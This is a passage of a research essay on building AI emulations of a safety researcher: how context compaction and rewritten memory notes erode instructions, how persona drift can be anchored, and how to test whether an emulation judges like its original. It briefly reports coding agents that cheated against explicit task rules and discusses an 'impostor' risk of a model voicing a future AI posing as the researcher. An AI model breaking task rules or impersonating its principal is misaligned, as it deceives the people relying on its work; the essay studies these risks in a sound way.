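Long runs involve many compactions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed agents that had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. Although the instructions for writing summaries included keeping constraints, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary starts from the previous one, so a rule omitted from one summary can't reappear in later ones.

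Part of that rise could come from a change in the mix of models, if the models that compact most often also leave out the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The agents that cheated had started cheating before their first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain the cheating.

Compacting much more often hardly changed the scores of the two models with the longest context windows. Salle and colleagues think this is because current benchmarks give a fixed goal and let agents keep their work on disk. A developer could therefore see steady progress from Roe's emulation while compaction was removing the parts of its instructions that describe Roe.

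Salle and colleagues checked 269 instructions that users had given in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Most of what distinguishes Roe falls into the last two groups, such as starting with a tiny experiment or never trusting an average over a large benchmark, so it may be the most likely to be lost in summaries.

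*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) adds that summaries tend to lose exact numbers, exceptions to general rules and fine distinctions before they lose the gist. A summary would therefore probably keep Roe's scepticism but lose her exceptions to it.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Some agents also keep lasting notes on lessons from earlier tasks and revise them over time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. They showed the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its notes after each. With those notes, it solved only 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote notes on all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage.

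Choosing puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the fall in accuracy, because some of those successes were luck. In a fairer repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% with no notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten rounds.

Stronger models also got worse over time. Four coding agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had full control over their own notes for 400 steps. All four improved at first, then fell 10 to 22 points from their peaks, though Claude Sonnet 5 still ended above its score with no notes. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting the notes often removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. For example, a note that Roe dropped a complicated method because a simple one did as well could become a rule that Roe avoids complicated methods. In several tests, plain records of past attempts worked about as well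 as the distilled lessons.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that lessons written into memory one after another accumulate errors, even when each one helps with the task it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. A language model classified 52% of these failures as caused by a stored item the agent had followed, and the most common fault was an error in the item itself.

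The researchers could see the notes getting worse because these tasks have correct answers. A false belief in the notes about what Roe wants might go unnoticed, because the emulation's experiments could still succeed.

### How a researcher's own memory differs

People also misremember. They compress many experiences into general impressions, which psychologists have found can blur the details. Roe could reread an old note that she favours behavioural tests and take it more seriously than she did when she wrote it.

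A human researcher can check her note against other evidence. She may remember writing it in a bad week, when the lab's only detector was broken, or a colleague may point out that she argued the opposite in March. The emulation has no separate memory of the day it wrote a note, because information that a compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). An archive of earlier notes doesn't help if it too contains only summaries. In that case, according to *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), what the agent removed is gone for good.

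An emulation also becomes less like Roe when it misremembers something, but Roe's own false memories don't have that effect. If she misremembers why she dropped a method and plans her next project accordingly, the plan is still hers, and a faithful emulation would have to match it.

A developer can keep Roe's papers in files that compaction doesn't alter, so that the emulation can reread them. Rereading would let it correct a misquoted result or a method wrongly attributed to her, but not the note about behavioural tests, because it wrote that note to answer a question her papers leave open.

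## What keeps an emulation close to the person during long use?

Anchoring is any technique that pulls an emulation back toward the original during use. Rereading Roe's papers during a run is a simple form of it. A language model can hold information about Roe in its weights or its context. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) points out that the context is lost when the session ends unless something puts it back.

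Some anchors therefore put text back into the context, and others train the person into the model's weights. A developer can also push its activations toward a persona, keep each run short, or ask Roe. Researchers have tested most of these methods on survey respondents, simulated patients and imitations of famous scientists, usually in conversations much shorter than a research run. Nobody seems to have tested them on an emulated researcher at work.

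### Repeating the description

A 500-word description of Roe makes up 10% of a 5,000-word context, but only 0.5% of a 100,000-word one. Ko and Geiping mention a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B, talking to a copy of itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. The suspected cause was that the model paid less attention to its instructions as the conversation grew. The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions.

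Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested when to do this and what to repeat. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The researchers chose ADHD because it has a standard questionnaire on which observers rate 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages. After every four messages, all four models rated those messages without seeing the persona's instructions.

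In the fixed schedule, a reminder came after messages 8, 16 and 24. In the adaptive schedule, it came whenever the symptom score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The reminder was either two sentences telling the model to remember its persona or a repeat of the complete description. In another adaptive condition, a second model compared each symptom's current strength with its starting strength and wrote a few sentences of correction.

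| Condition | Symptom score after 4 messages | Score after 28 messages | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

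Without reminders, most of the student's symptoms disappeared. Every kind of reminder slowed this loss without stopping it. Giving reminders only after the student had drifted worked no better overall than giving them on a fixed schedule, perhaps because the drift had to become large before it triggered a reminder. The full description worked better than the short reminder when the researchers pooled all the data, but not reliably at either of the two symptom levels they tested.

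The 87% applies only to the decline after message 8, when corrections could first take effect. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 7.7 points with tailored corrections and 19.9 without reminders. About 6 of those 7.7 points were lost before the first correction, so a developer should probably start correcting earlier.

The effect of a reminder also wore off quickly. The software showed each one to the model for a single reply and then removed it. With the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points in a stretch without a reminder and hardly changed in a stretch with one. Part of that difference comes from the steep decline early on, before any reminder. In separate runs, five reminders did slightly better than three.

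The tailored corrections may have had an unfair advantage, because the model that wrote them used the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. They also pulled the student back to its own behaviour in the first four messages, which might have been a poor portrayal. If Roe's emulation started out too agreeable, this method would keep it that way.

A developer could write a similar checklist for Roe, with items such as whether she asks for a simpler comparison before accepting a method. It would have to measure the emulation's behaviour rather than its description of Roe. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could still describe their personas correctly after those personas had faded from their behaviour in conversation. The emulation could also follow the checklist without recovering Roe's judgment, a weakness shared by the anchor that Ding and colleagues tested.

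### Retrieving the person's own words

Retrieval searches the record before each step and puts the most relevant passages into the context. It can bring back, in Roe's own words, the exceptions that a short description leaves out. Leins and colleagues describe two role-playing systems from 2026 that work roughly this way. One keeps different kinds of knowledge about a character in separate stores and looks for missing information when a reply goes wrong. The other makes the model recall the relevant facts before it answers. Both improved consistency, but a role-playing system can usually find a relevant fact, and there may not be one for a problem Roe never worked on.

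Searching Roe's writing often won't help her emulation, because she never wrote about deception detection. The search will return whichever passages on reward hacking share the most words with the question. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern similarly objects that retrieval struggles with anything novel and with things nobody knows to search for.

The emulation also usually writes the search query, so if it has drifted toward behavioural tests, it will look for passages about them and find some. A developer could reduce this by running the same few searches at every decision, such as one for the times Roe abandoned a method. The emulation's own notes should stay out of the searchable record, or the search will return them as if Roe had written them.

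### Training the person into the weights

Fine-tuning stores the person in the model's weights, so compacting the context cannot remove them. In Merrill and Srivastava's simulated meetings, fine-tuned speakers drifted less than prompted ones. But *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning tends to remove what is unusual about a person. In its example, a model tends to turn a climate activist who supports nuclear energy into a typical climate activist.

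Their alternative freezes the main model and trains small additions to it. One addition turns a summary of the person's background into a few artificial words in the model's input. Training also pulls the model's internal state toward the answer the person gave to each question and away from the answers they rejected. They tested this on survey data from seven topics, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and people who were not in the training data. Average accuracy rose from about 28% with a prompt alone to 38–41%.

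The results on politics are a reason for caution, because training may have moved the models from one stock set of answers to a more common one without teaching them much about individuals. With a prompt alone, all three models scored exactly 13.8%, as they would if they gave the same answers whoever they were imitating. After training, two scored 48.4% and 47.2%. In a middle condition, two models averaged 30.5% with a standard deviation of 23.6, which is what one run at 13.8% and one at 47.2% would produce. The method also needs the person's true answers to learn from, and Roe has given none on deception detection.

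Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to simulated patients, students and conversation partners. Simulated patients with depression tended to be "cured" after a few kind remarks, and in earlier work simulated students were easily persuaded to adopt whatever learning style was easiest to teach.

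One study checked whether each line agreed with the persona's description, whether it agreed with the character's earlier lines, and whether the character's answers to questions showed stable beliefs. Lines mostly agreed with earlier lines, even in models that often contradicted the description. One small model playing a patient scored 0.98 out of 1 for agreement with its own earlier lines and 0.67 for agreement with its description. An emulation can therefore drift away from Roe without contradicting itself, and checking its log for contradictions would not reveal the drift.

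They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, rewarding it whenever a larger model judged a line consistent with the description. In conversations of 10 to 60 turns, consistency rose by 58.5% for conversation partners, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and it stayed high in the longer conversations. Human raters agreed only weakly with one another, and the larger model agreed with them somewhat more often.

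This is the strongest evidence that training can keep a character consistent for dozens of turns. However, the reward is based on how well the model matches a description, so any character that fits the description gets full reward, and many researchers would fit a one-page description of Roe.

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* considers a more ambitious reward. In its thought experiment, developers use about ten training episodes to make a capable AI act exactly as a given alignment researcher would, and hope that it continues to do so in new situations. Someone would have to judge what the researcher would have done, and in situations the record doesn't cover, only the researcher can judge that with any authority.

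### Steering activations toward a persona

A persona vector is like the Assistant Axis but corresponds to a single trait, such as scepticism. Researchers find one by comparing the model's average activations when it shows the trait with those when it does not. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, which then no longer depends on text that can lose influence in a long context. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models lack.

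Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering vectors on 50 targets with Llama 3.1 8B, including imitations of Alan Turing, Marie Curie and Albert Einstein. They built each vector from 200 examples, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 on how well they showed the target.

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
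| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting for general dispositions but was much worse for particular people. It also lowered average coherence from about 88 to 49 and relevance to the question from about 80 to 44. These averages may include settings where the steering was too strong. Bas and Novak think a vector can change how a model talks but cannot supply the knowledge it needs about Curie. They tested one small model and steered only one of its layers.

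Newer methods do better, but they also give up coherence. On a set of persona-vector traits in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), one of the strongest methods scored 99.1 for trait expression in Llama 3.1 8B when the text could be somewhat less coherent than prompted text, and 76.5 when it had to be as coherent. With the same stricter requirement, a simple method close to Bas and Novak's fell from 49.8 to 30.2.

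Emulating Roe would also take many vectors, for traits such as scepticism, bluntness and a taste for small experiments, and these vectors can interfere with one another. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reduces this interference among five personality traits by fitting each vector with the earlier ones switched on. Even so, the combined vectors would describe a type of researcher rather than Roe in particular.

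Persona vectors may be more useful for noticing drift. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), earlier work in 2026 found that directions for personality traits detected the traits well but steered them less well. A developer could use a persona vector to monitor the emulation's scepticism and investigate if it fell. A normal reading would not rule out drift, since Ding and colleagues saw activations return to the assistant's range while the answers stayed the same. Activation capping does not help here, because it holds the model to the assistant's character rather than the person's.

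### Waking up on the same day

Restarting the emulation avoids long contexts. A commenter on johnswentworth's post about simulating alignment researchers calls this idea a "groundhog day". The simulated researcher wakes repeatedly on the same date, with a written record of all their previous work but no memory of doing it. In practice, the date would move forward with the real calendar, and the AI would occasionally ask the real researcher a question to check that its predictions were still accurate.

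The main reason for staying near today's date was to avoid the impostor problem, in which the model predicts text by a future AI posing as the researcher. Some risk remains if an AI takeover could happen during the repeated day, though a model that knows enough about the present could rule one out.

The scheme should also limit persona drift, because each morning the emulation starts from Roe's real papers, with no logs in its context and no compacted version of its instructions. But some drift comes early, as in the coding sessions, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after one step. Any bias the emulation starts with, such as a pull toward the field's consensus, will also return every morning.

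The notes are the other weak point, because the emulation wrote them and its errors can survive a restart through them. In the earlier example, a 1,000-step run that never recovered from an error spent an average of 368 steps off course. If the emulation restarts every 100 steps and the notes never pass on an error, the average falls to about 49 steps. It is about 116 if half the errors survive each restart, and 368 again if they all do.

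The notes should therefore contain results, code and arguments, but not statements about what Roe prefers, which the emulation can get from her papers each morning. This would keep out the note about behavioural tests but not the month of experiments that followed from it, and having many finished experiments on one approach is itself a reason to continue with it.

Roe would also have to read her way back into the project every day, and after 200 days reading the notes could take the whole day. She would never build up skill or hunches that she cannot write down. The result differs from Roe after a year of doing the work, because the scheme produces Roe as she is today, reading notes on that year.

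### Asking the original

Asking Roe is the only anchor that adds new information about her. The theory behind DAgger also supports asking her, as long as her answers are about situations the emulation has reached.

Gwern's *Guardian Angels* proposes a model that emulates one person's values and preferences, does most of their work, and refers hard decisions back to them. Gwern has a commercial interest in the idea because his startup, Guardian Angel Intelligence, exists to build it.

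The model would keep updating its weights on new text, so that corrections would last beyond the session. Mixing in perhaps 5% old data would keep it from forgetting its other skills. Gwern estimates that this costs at least three times as much as running an ordinary frozen model, and more than six times as much with the several copies he wants for measuring uncertainty. He advises designers to budget more than $1,000 a month per person.

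The system would draw its questions from the copies' disagreements and train on each answer. He expects many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. The system could judge how useful a question was by how much the answer changed its written profile of the person. He would also let the emulation talk to itself until the conversation went wrong, then write his own replies from that point and add them to the training data. This is close to DAgger with a person as the expert.

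The complete system is untested. In summer 2026, Gwern was exploring a prototype trained on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages, and planned to check how well it predicted his recent comments. He reports no results. He cites research on individual parts of the system, such as updating a model while it reads, but the measure in that research is text prediction. He eventually hopes to type a one-sentence topic and get an essay he could publish without heavy revision.

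Gwern plans to train on the model's own commentary about what the person's statements mean, which looks risky for an emulated researcher. If the model misreads Roe, the misreading would go into its weights, where it is harder to find than in a notebook. He would keep a permanent log of everything, so a developer could at least retrain from the original text.

The other risk is that disagreement between copies is an unreliable sign that a question falls outside the record. If every copy falls back on the field's consensus, they will all agree, and the system won't ask Roe about the questions where her views are unusual. A developer could address this by asking her a few randomly chosen questions, including some the emulation is sure about.

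Roe's time is also limited. If a thousand copies are working and she answers 20 questions a day, each copy gets one answer every 50 days. Sharing the answers helps when copies face similar choices.

### When the original would have changed her mind

All these anchors except asking Roe tie the emulation to what she was like before the project began. That limits drift, but it also limits the changes of mind that research should produce. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified shifts in perspective. For example, a simulated patient who recovers after two kind remarks is unrealistic, but one who slowly improves with good therapy is not. Both stop matching their original description.

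Suppose the emulation compares a detector with behavioural tests and finds that the detector catches 90% of the cheating, while the best test catches 50%. Roe would probably switch to the detector. An hourly reminder that she prefers simple methods may send the emulation back to the tests. A reminder that she prefers a simple method unless a complicated one clearly beats it would let the emulation switch. Reminders do less harm if they describe how Roe responds to evidence, not her conclusions.

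That does not solve the problem completely, since a year of research can change how someone responds to evidence. Roe might come to trust large benchmarks after working with a good one, and her record would not show when. Continuous training on her answers would capture such a change only if the real Roe changed in that way, and she is not doing the project.

When a long-running emulation reverses a view, a developer can at least check whether the evidence caused the change. The developer starts a fresh copy from Roe's real record and shows it only the result that seemed to prompt the reversal. If the fresh copy also changes its mind, the result is probably the cause. If it doesn't, the cause may be something in the long context or the combined effect of dozens of small observations. The test can't distinguish between these two, and the fresh copy shares the underlying model's tendency to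 agree with whatever it reads. Asking about such reversals would be a good use of Roe's 20 answers a day.

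## Does sounding like a researcher mean judging like one?

A developer who anchors an emulation needs to check whether the anchor has worked. An obvious test is to mix the emulation's answers with the original's and ask people who know the original's work to pick out the real ones. The best-known experiment of this kind tested an imitation of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who took part.

### A language model of Daniel Dennett

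Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, about two million words. Dennett then wrote answers to ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will. For each question, the researchers collected four answers from the model, using a prompt that contained only an interviewer's question followed by Dennett's name.

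They did not select the model's answers for quality. They discarded answers more than five words shorter than Dennett's, one that described him in the third person and one that might have caused offence. They also cut longer answers to about the length of Dennett's and made the punctuation uniform.

Readers saw all five answers to a question and guessed which was Dennett's. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how much it resembled something he might say. Lay participants, most of whom had never heard of him, saw only five of the questions and tried to pick the answer given by an "actual human philosopher".

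| Readers | Picked the real answer | Rating of real answers | Rating of machine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Dennett experts | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| 302 readers of a philosophy blog | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| 98 lay participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The lay participants' score did not differ significantly from the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers had predicted that the experts would score at least 80%.

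Some of the experts' success probably came from a superficial clue. Dennett called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used their surnames or, in one answer, only pronouns. Some readers said afterwards that they had noticed this. The experts did best on the questions about these two philosophers, with 80% and 76% correct, and averaged about 44% on the other eight.

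On two questions, more experts picked a machine answer than picked Dennett's. One was whether people could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts picked his answer. Eleven picked a machine answer saying that some existing robots already have beliefs, and eight picked another machine answer.

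Dennett's early work can be read as generous about ascribing beliefs to machines, which gave the experts a reason for their choice. He later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he does think chess computers are very limited agents with beliefs about the pieces and the rules.

The other question was about free will. Dennett answered that the questioner was already showing free will by asking for reasons and weighing them. Eight experts chose this answer, and eleven chose a machine answer that began by distinguishing types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. That is a standard opening for philosophers who think free will is compatible with physical determinism, and Dennett was a prominent one.

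In another machine answer to the same question, "Dennett" said he was working on a book called *Freedom Evolves*, which would appear the following year. One expert chose this answer even though the book had come out in 2003, almost two decades before the experiment.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do. The ten questions also covered recurring themes in Dennett's work, which makes them much easier than the questions people would want to ask an emulated researcher. But the experiment's design shows a problem that better models would not remove.

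### Why recognition favours the typical answer

An expert who doesn't know what Dennett wrote can only pick the answer that sounds most like his books. That won't be his actual answer whenever he says something his readers don't expect.

Suppose Tamsin Roe answers ten questions, and on seven of them she says what readers of her papers would expect. Her emulation answers each question four times, always giving the expected answer in slightly different words. Readers trying to pick out Roe's own answer choose at random among those that sound right. They pick hers one time in five on the seven questions and never on the other three, so they identify her 14% of the time.

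Suppose a different emulation reproduces Roe's spread of answers perfectly, surprises included. Nobody could tell its answers from hers, so readers would pick hers 20% of the time. It would therefore look worse on this test than the emulation that misses every surprise. If readers identify the original less often than chance, a tester should suspect that the emulation is too typical rather than unusually good.

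Fine-tuning may make the wording too typical as well. Schwitzgebel and colleagues searched for five-word phrases that also occurred in the training texts. They counted about 38 per thousand words in the model's answers and about 24 in Dennett's own. Most were stock expressions with little philosophical content. The researchers suggest that the model may be a "supernormal" Dennett, more prone to his favourite phrasing than he was.

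Another answer in their data had the reverse fault. It called consciousness one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe, and the experts gave it 1.20 out of 5, tied for the lowest rating. Lay participants gave it 3.59, above their average for Dennett's own answers. It sounded like philosophy to people who could not check it against his views.

On a problem Roe never wrote about, even her colleagues are closer to the lay participants' position. They know how she writes, but nobody has read her opinion on deception detection. Only Roe could recognise her own view there, so a recognition test with other readers mostly measures whether the emulation sounds like her.

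### Proposals that pass for a researcher's

Research proposals show the gap more clearly, because reviewers can rate their quality separately from their source. Baig, Joren and Benton report in *TASTE* (2026) that they entered two machine-written proposals in a real selection meeting for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, in December 2025. They had picked the two from 40 candidates and lightly edited the style. The selectors did not know in advance that a model had written them, and nobody noticed.

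One proposal finished 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals are too few to estimate anything, but both had passed equally well as a researcher's work.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas and compared them with papers from human communities. In blind expert review, the machine proposals trailed the 2026 papers by the smallest margin in presentation and the largest in expected success.

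The models also took up the communities' tasks and methods, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Their match with human ideas was only 18% of the level humans achieved. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst in the review, so most of these ideas were not good ones that people had overlooked. None of the models was imitating a particular researcher.

### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

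Baig and colleagues' main experiment, The AI Safety Taste Evaluation, tested judgment while requiring hardly any writing from the model. The model reads two AI safety research proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher scored higher.

To build it, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated the proposals, four per question. Each researcher rated alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and could revise the scores. They also reported their confidence.

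Before discussion, two researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments made with strong confidence. The benchmark keeps only pairs where a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion scored the two proposals at least two points apart on the five-point scale, and it limits how often any proposal can appear. On the remaining 92 pairs, other researchers' scores agreed with the label 77% of the time.

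The models scored far below this. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, slightly above chance, and the other 18 models were within two standard deviations of chance.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |
| Other researchers | 77% |

Even Fable 5's result could be luck. With 92 pairs, one standard deviation is about 5 points. If 19 models were guessing independently, there would be roughly a 40% chance of at least one scoring two standard deviations above 50%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both.

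Two of the models' errors would matter for an emulation. Some models gave different judgments when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order, with their probabilities shifting by up to 25 points on average. Models also tended to favour whichever proposal better answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. One would expect an assistant to reward whatever follows the request. An emulation of Roe might likewise favour a project because it neatly answers the user's question, when Roe would think it the wrong question.

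The benchmark's prompts told the model to predict the judgment of one anonymised researcher. But the standard version gave no information about that person, so the model could only draw on what it knew about safety researchers in general. Telling models to simulate a particular reviewer gave no consistent benefit. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46% and Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

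When the models saw the researchers' earlier scores and comments, Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. In one explanation, a model slightly favored a proposal partly because its rival was built on synthetic data, and the researcher had marked down proposals that relied heavily on such data. Baig and colleagues regard this as a crude rule used in place of judgment. An emulation given Roe's preference for tiny experiments could make the same mistake by approving any experiment just because it is small.

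### A group's taste or one person's

Baig and colleagues use the 77% as an estimate of expert performance, which suits their aim of finding models that could stand in for experienced reviewers. But it measures how often colleagues match a researcher's choice, so it is the field baseline for an emulation of that researcher. The emulation would have to score above 77% on these pairs to show that it had learned anything specific to that researcher.

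We have no self-agreement ceiling, which would show how consistently each researcher scores the same proposals, because the researchers rescored them only after a discussion. So the 53% agreement before the discussion could mean that researchers have very different tastes, or that each of them is inconsistent.

The discussions give some indication. Fable 5 classified 129 disagreements from transcripts, and in 23% of them the researchers expected different empirical results, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A faithful emulation ought to reproduce these differences. But in 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work.

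The benchmark also has a small version of the test for personal taste, which uses the pairs where the person dissents. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores went against the label. Fable 5 was right on 56% of these, compared with 64% of the 63 pairs where the others agreed with the label. Sixteen pairs are too few to show whether the drop is real.

Other limits apply to both uses. The 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, all written by one model, and the researchers sometimes judged areas outside their expertise. Six people supplied all the labels, and one supplied 38. Without the four proposals that appear most often, the other researchers' agreement falls from 77% to about 70%.

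### Training on preferences

Models do better after training on research preferences, though most of that training teaches a group's taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to compare papers using signals such as citations, and defends this by citing Hume's idea that a standard of taste emerges from the joint verdict of qualified judges. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses institutions' selection decisions. Fine-tuning directly on those decisions worked better than using reinforcement learning to make a model reason its way to a verdict. Either kind of training could give an emulation a better sense of what the field rewards, but that would not help on questions where Roe disagrees with the field.

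Gu and colleagues trained each reward model on one student's ratings. The models were 77% to 80% accurate, but most of that accuracy came from taste that both students shared. These figures are not comparable with the 60% on the safety proposals, because the tests used different kinds of pairs and each reward model learned from 1,600 ratings.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, needed far fewer. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices between pairs of proposals, and the test was to predict ten more choices by each of them. A language model first scored every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, depth and generality. A formula then turned the difference between two proposals' scores into a predicted preference:

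U = w · x + (adjustments from rules)

Here x is the list of differences on the six criteria and w is the weight on each. A rule covers a preference that depends on circumstances, which fixed weights would miss. The weights start from values fitted to the verdicts of a panel of language models that had seen how the research turned out. The 15 choices then shift the weights toward the individual, and the system adds a personal rule only if the rule predicts choices it was not fitted to.

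A prediction counted as correct only if the model made it with the proposals in both orders, and choices the researcher felt sure about counted for more. Guessing at random but choosing the same proposal in both orders would score about 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the 15 choices in its prompt | 0.479 |
| GPT-5.5 with a written profile of the researcher | 0.481 |
| Group weights and rules, nothing personal | 0.680 |
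| Group weights and rules, adapted to the person | 0.693 |

The method beats prompting easily, and nearly all of the gain comes from the group. With 70 test choices in total, the last step from 0.680 to 0.693 amounts to about one choice. A version that began with random weights and a cruder scoring guide still reached 0.670 after adapting to the 15 choices, so those choices contain information, but most of it seems to overlap with what the group model had already learned. Prompting came closer to the full method with another model, Claude Opus 5, which scored 0.634 from a written profile, compared with 0.664 for the full method.

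Fan and colleagues show that some differences are personal. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, and the version with personal rules recovered more of these conflicts than the version with adjusted weights alone. Twenty researchers also used the system, and in 68% of the cases where their engagement differed, they engaged more with its suggestions than with those from a prompted model. That comparison doesn't separate personal taste from group taste, because the prompted model lacked both sets of weights.

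### Taking style out of the test

A tester can remove most of the influence of style by having the emulation's answers rewritten before they are judged. Gu and colleagues had a separate model rewrite each idea in neutral prose, removing promotional wording and unsupported certainty, before the reward model scored it. They did the same before language models compared the generators trained for different raters. The generator trained for another rater won only 3% to 37% of the pairs, so the rewriting had not removed what the raters were responding to.

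Skipping the rewriting during training seemed to make the results worse, but the evidence is not conclusive. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 76 pairs of ideas and preferred the one from the full method in 45. Flipping a fair coin 76 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

For Roe, the tester would also have to rewrite her real answers with the same instructions. Otherwise judges could pick out the only answer that still sounded like a person. Rewriting can also change what an answer says. If Roe calls a project a waste of two years, a rewriter told to remove unsupported certainty may report only that she has reservations, which loses the strength of her objection, a part of her judgment. Gu and colleagues note that they have not yet examined how well rewriting preserves content. Baig and colleagues, who matched the style of human and machine proposals, suspected that the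 style rules limited which ideas a proposal could express and that this favoured the machine. Someone who knows the subject should therefore compare a sample of the answers before and after rewriting.

Forced choices keep style from being mistaken for judgment, because the emulation returns only a letter. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and its current results and had them choose what to pursue next. They compared these choices with the future work the human authors had proposed, but did not treat those proposals as objectively right.

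Their scoring separates a model that repeatedly prefers a different direction from one whose choice is unstable. A single match rate would count both as failures, but they need different fixes. An emulation of Roe that always picks the same wrong project has a bias that a developer could look for, while one that keeps changing its choice may have no information about her. Different models shared some of their preferences for directions the authors had not chosen. An emulation's preferences may therefore come from its underlying model, and comparing it with emulations built on other models might not reveal this.

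Forced choices remove the emulation's style, but a model can still choose between two proposals by matching words if one of them uses Roe's favourite terms. That would repeat, in another form, the Harbin team's finding that word overlap rose while consistency with the person fell.

A tester can check whether an emulation judges like Roe or only matches her vocabulary by sometimes using her terms to describe the project she would reject. Suppose there are 100 pairs of projects. In 50 of them, only the project Roe would choose uses her terms, and in the other 50, only the project she would reject does. An emulation that only matches words would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second. One that scores 90% and 40% averages 65%, which looks like moderate success, but the 50-point gap shows that wording influences many of its choices. One that scores 65% on both sets has the same average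 but shows no sign of being influenced by wording. Roe would have to make her choices first, from plain descriptions, so that her liking for certain words doesn't affect them.

Other questions leave little room for style. Roe and her emulation could each divide 100 days of work among five projects, give the probability that an experiment will succeed, or name the result that would make them abandon a project. The tester can score the first two from the numbers. The third needs a judge, but a threshold such as "the detector catches fewer than 60% of cases" shows little of the writer's style.

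## Can an emulation be tested on the person's later work?

In a temporal holdout, the tester hides everything Roe published after a chosen date, asks a model to predict it, and compares the prediction with the actual work. The tester doesn't need Roe's participation or readers who can recognise Roe's opinions.

The Harbin team split each researcher's papers by topic and date, but gave the model the researcher's description of the problem. A stricter holdout test would require the model to find the problem on its own. The largest test of this kind measures predictions of what a whole community will publish, which is much easier to match than one person's next paper.

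### Forecasting a community

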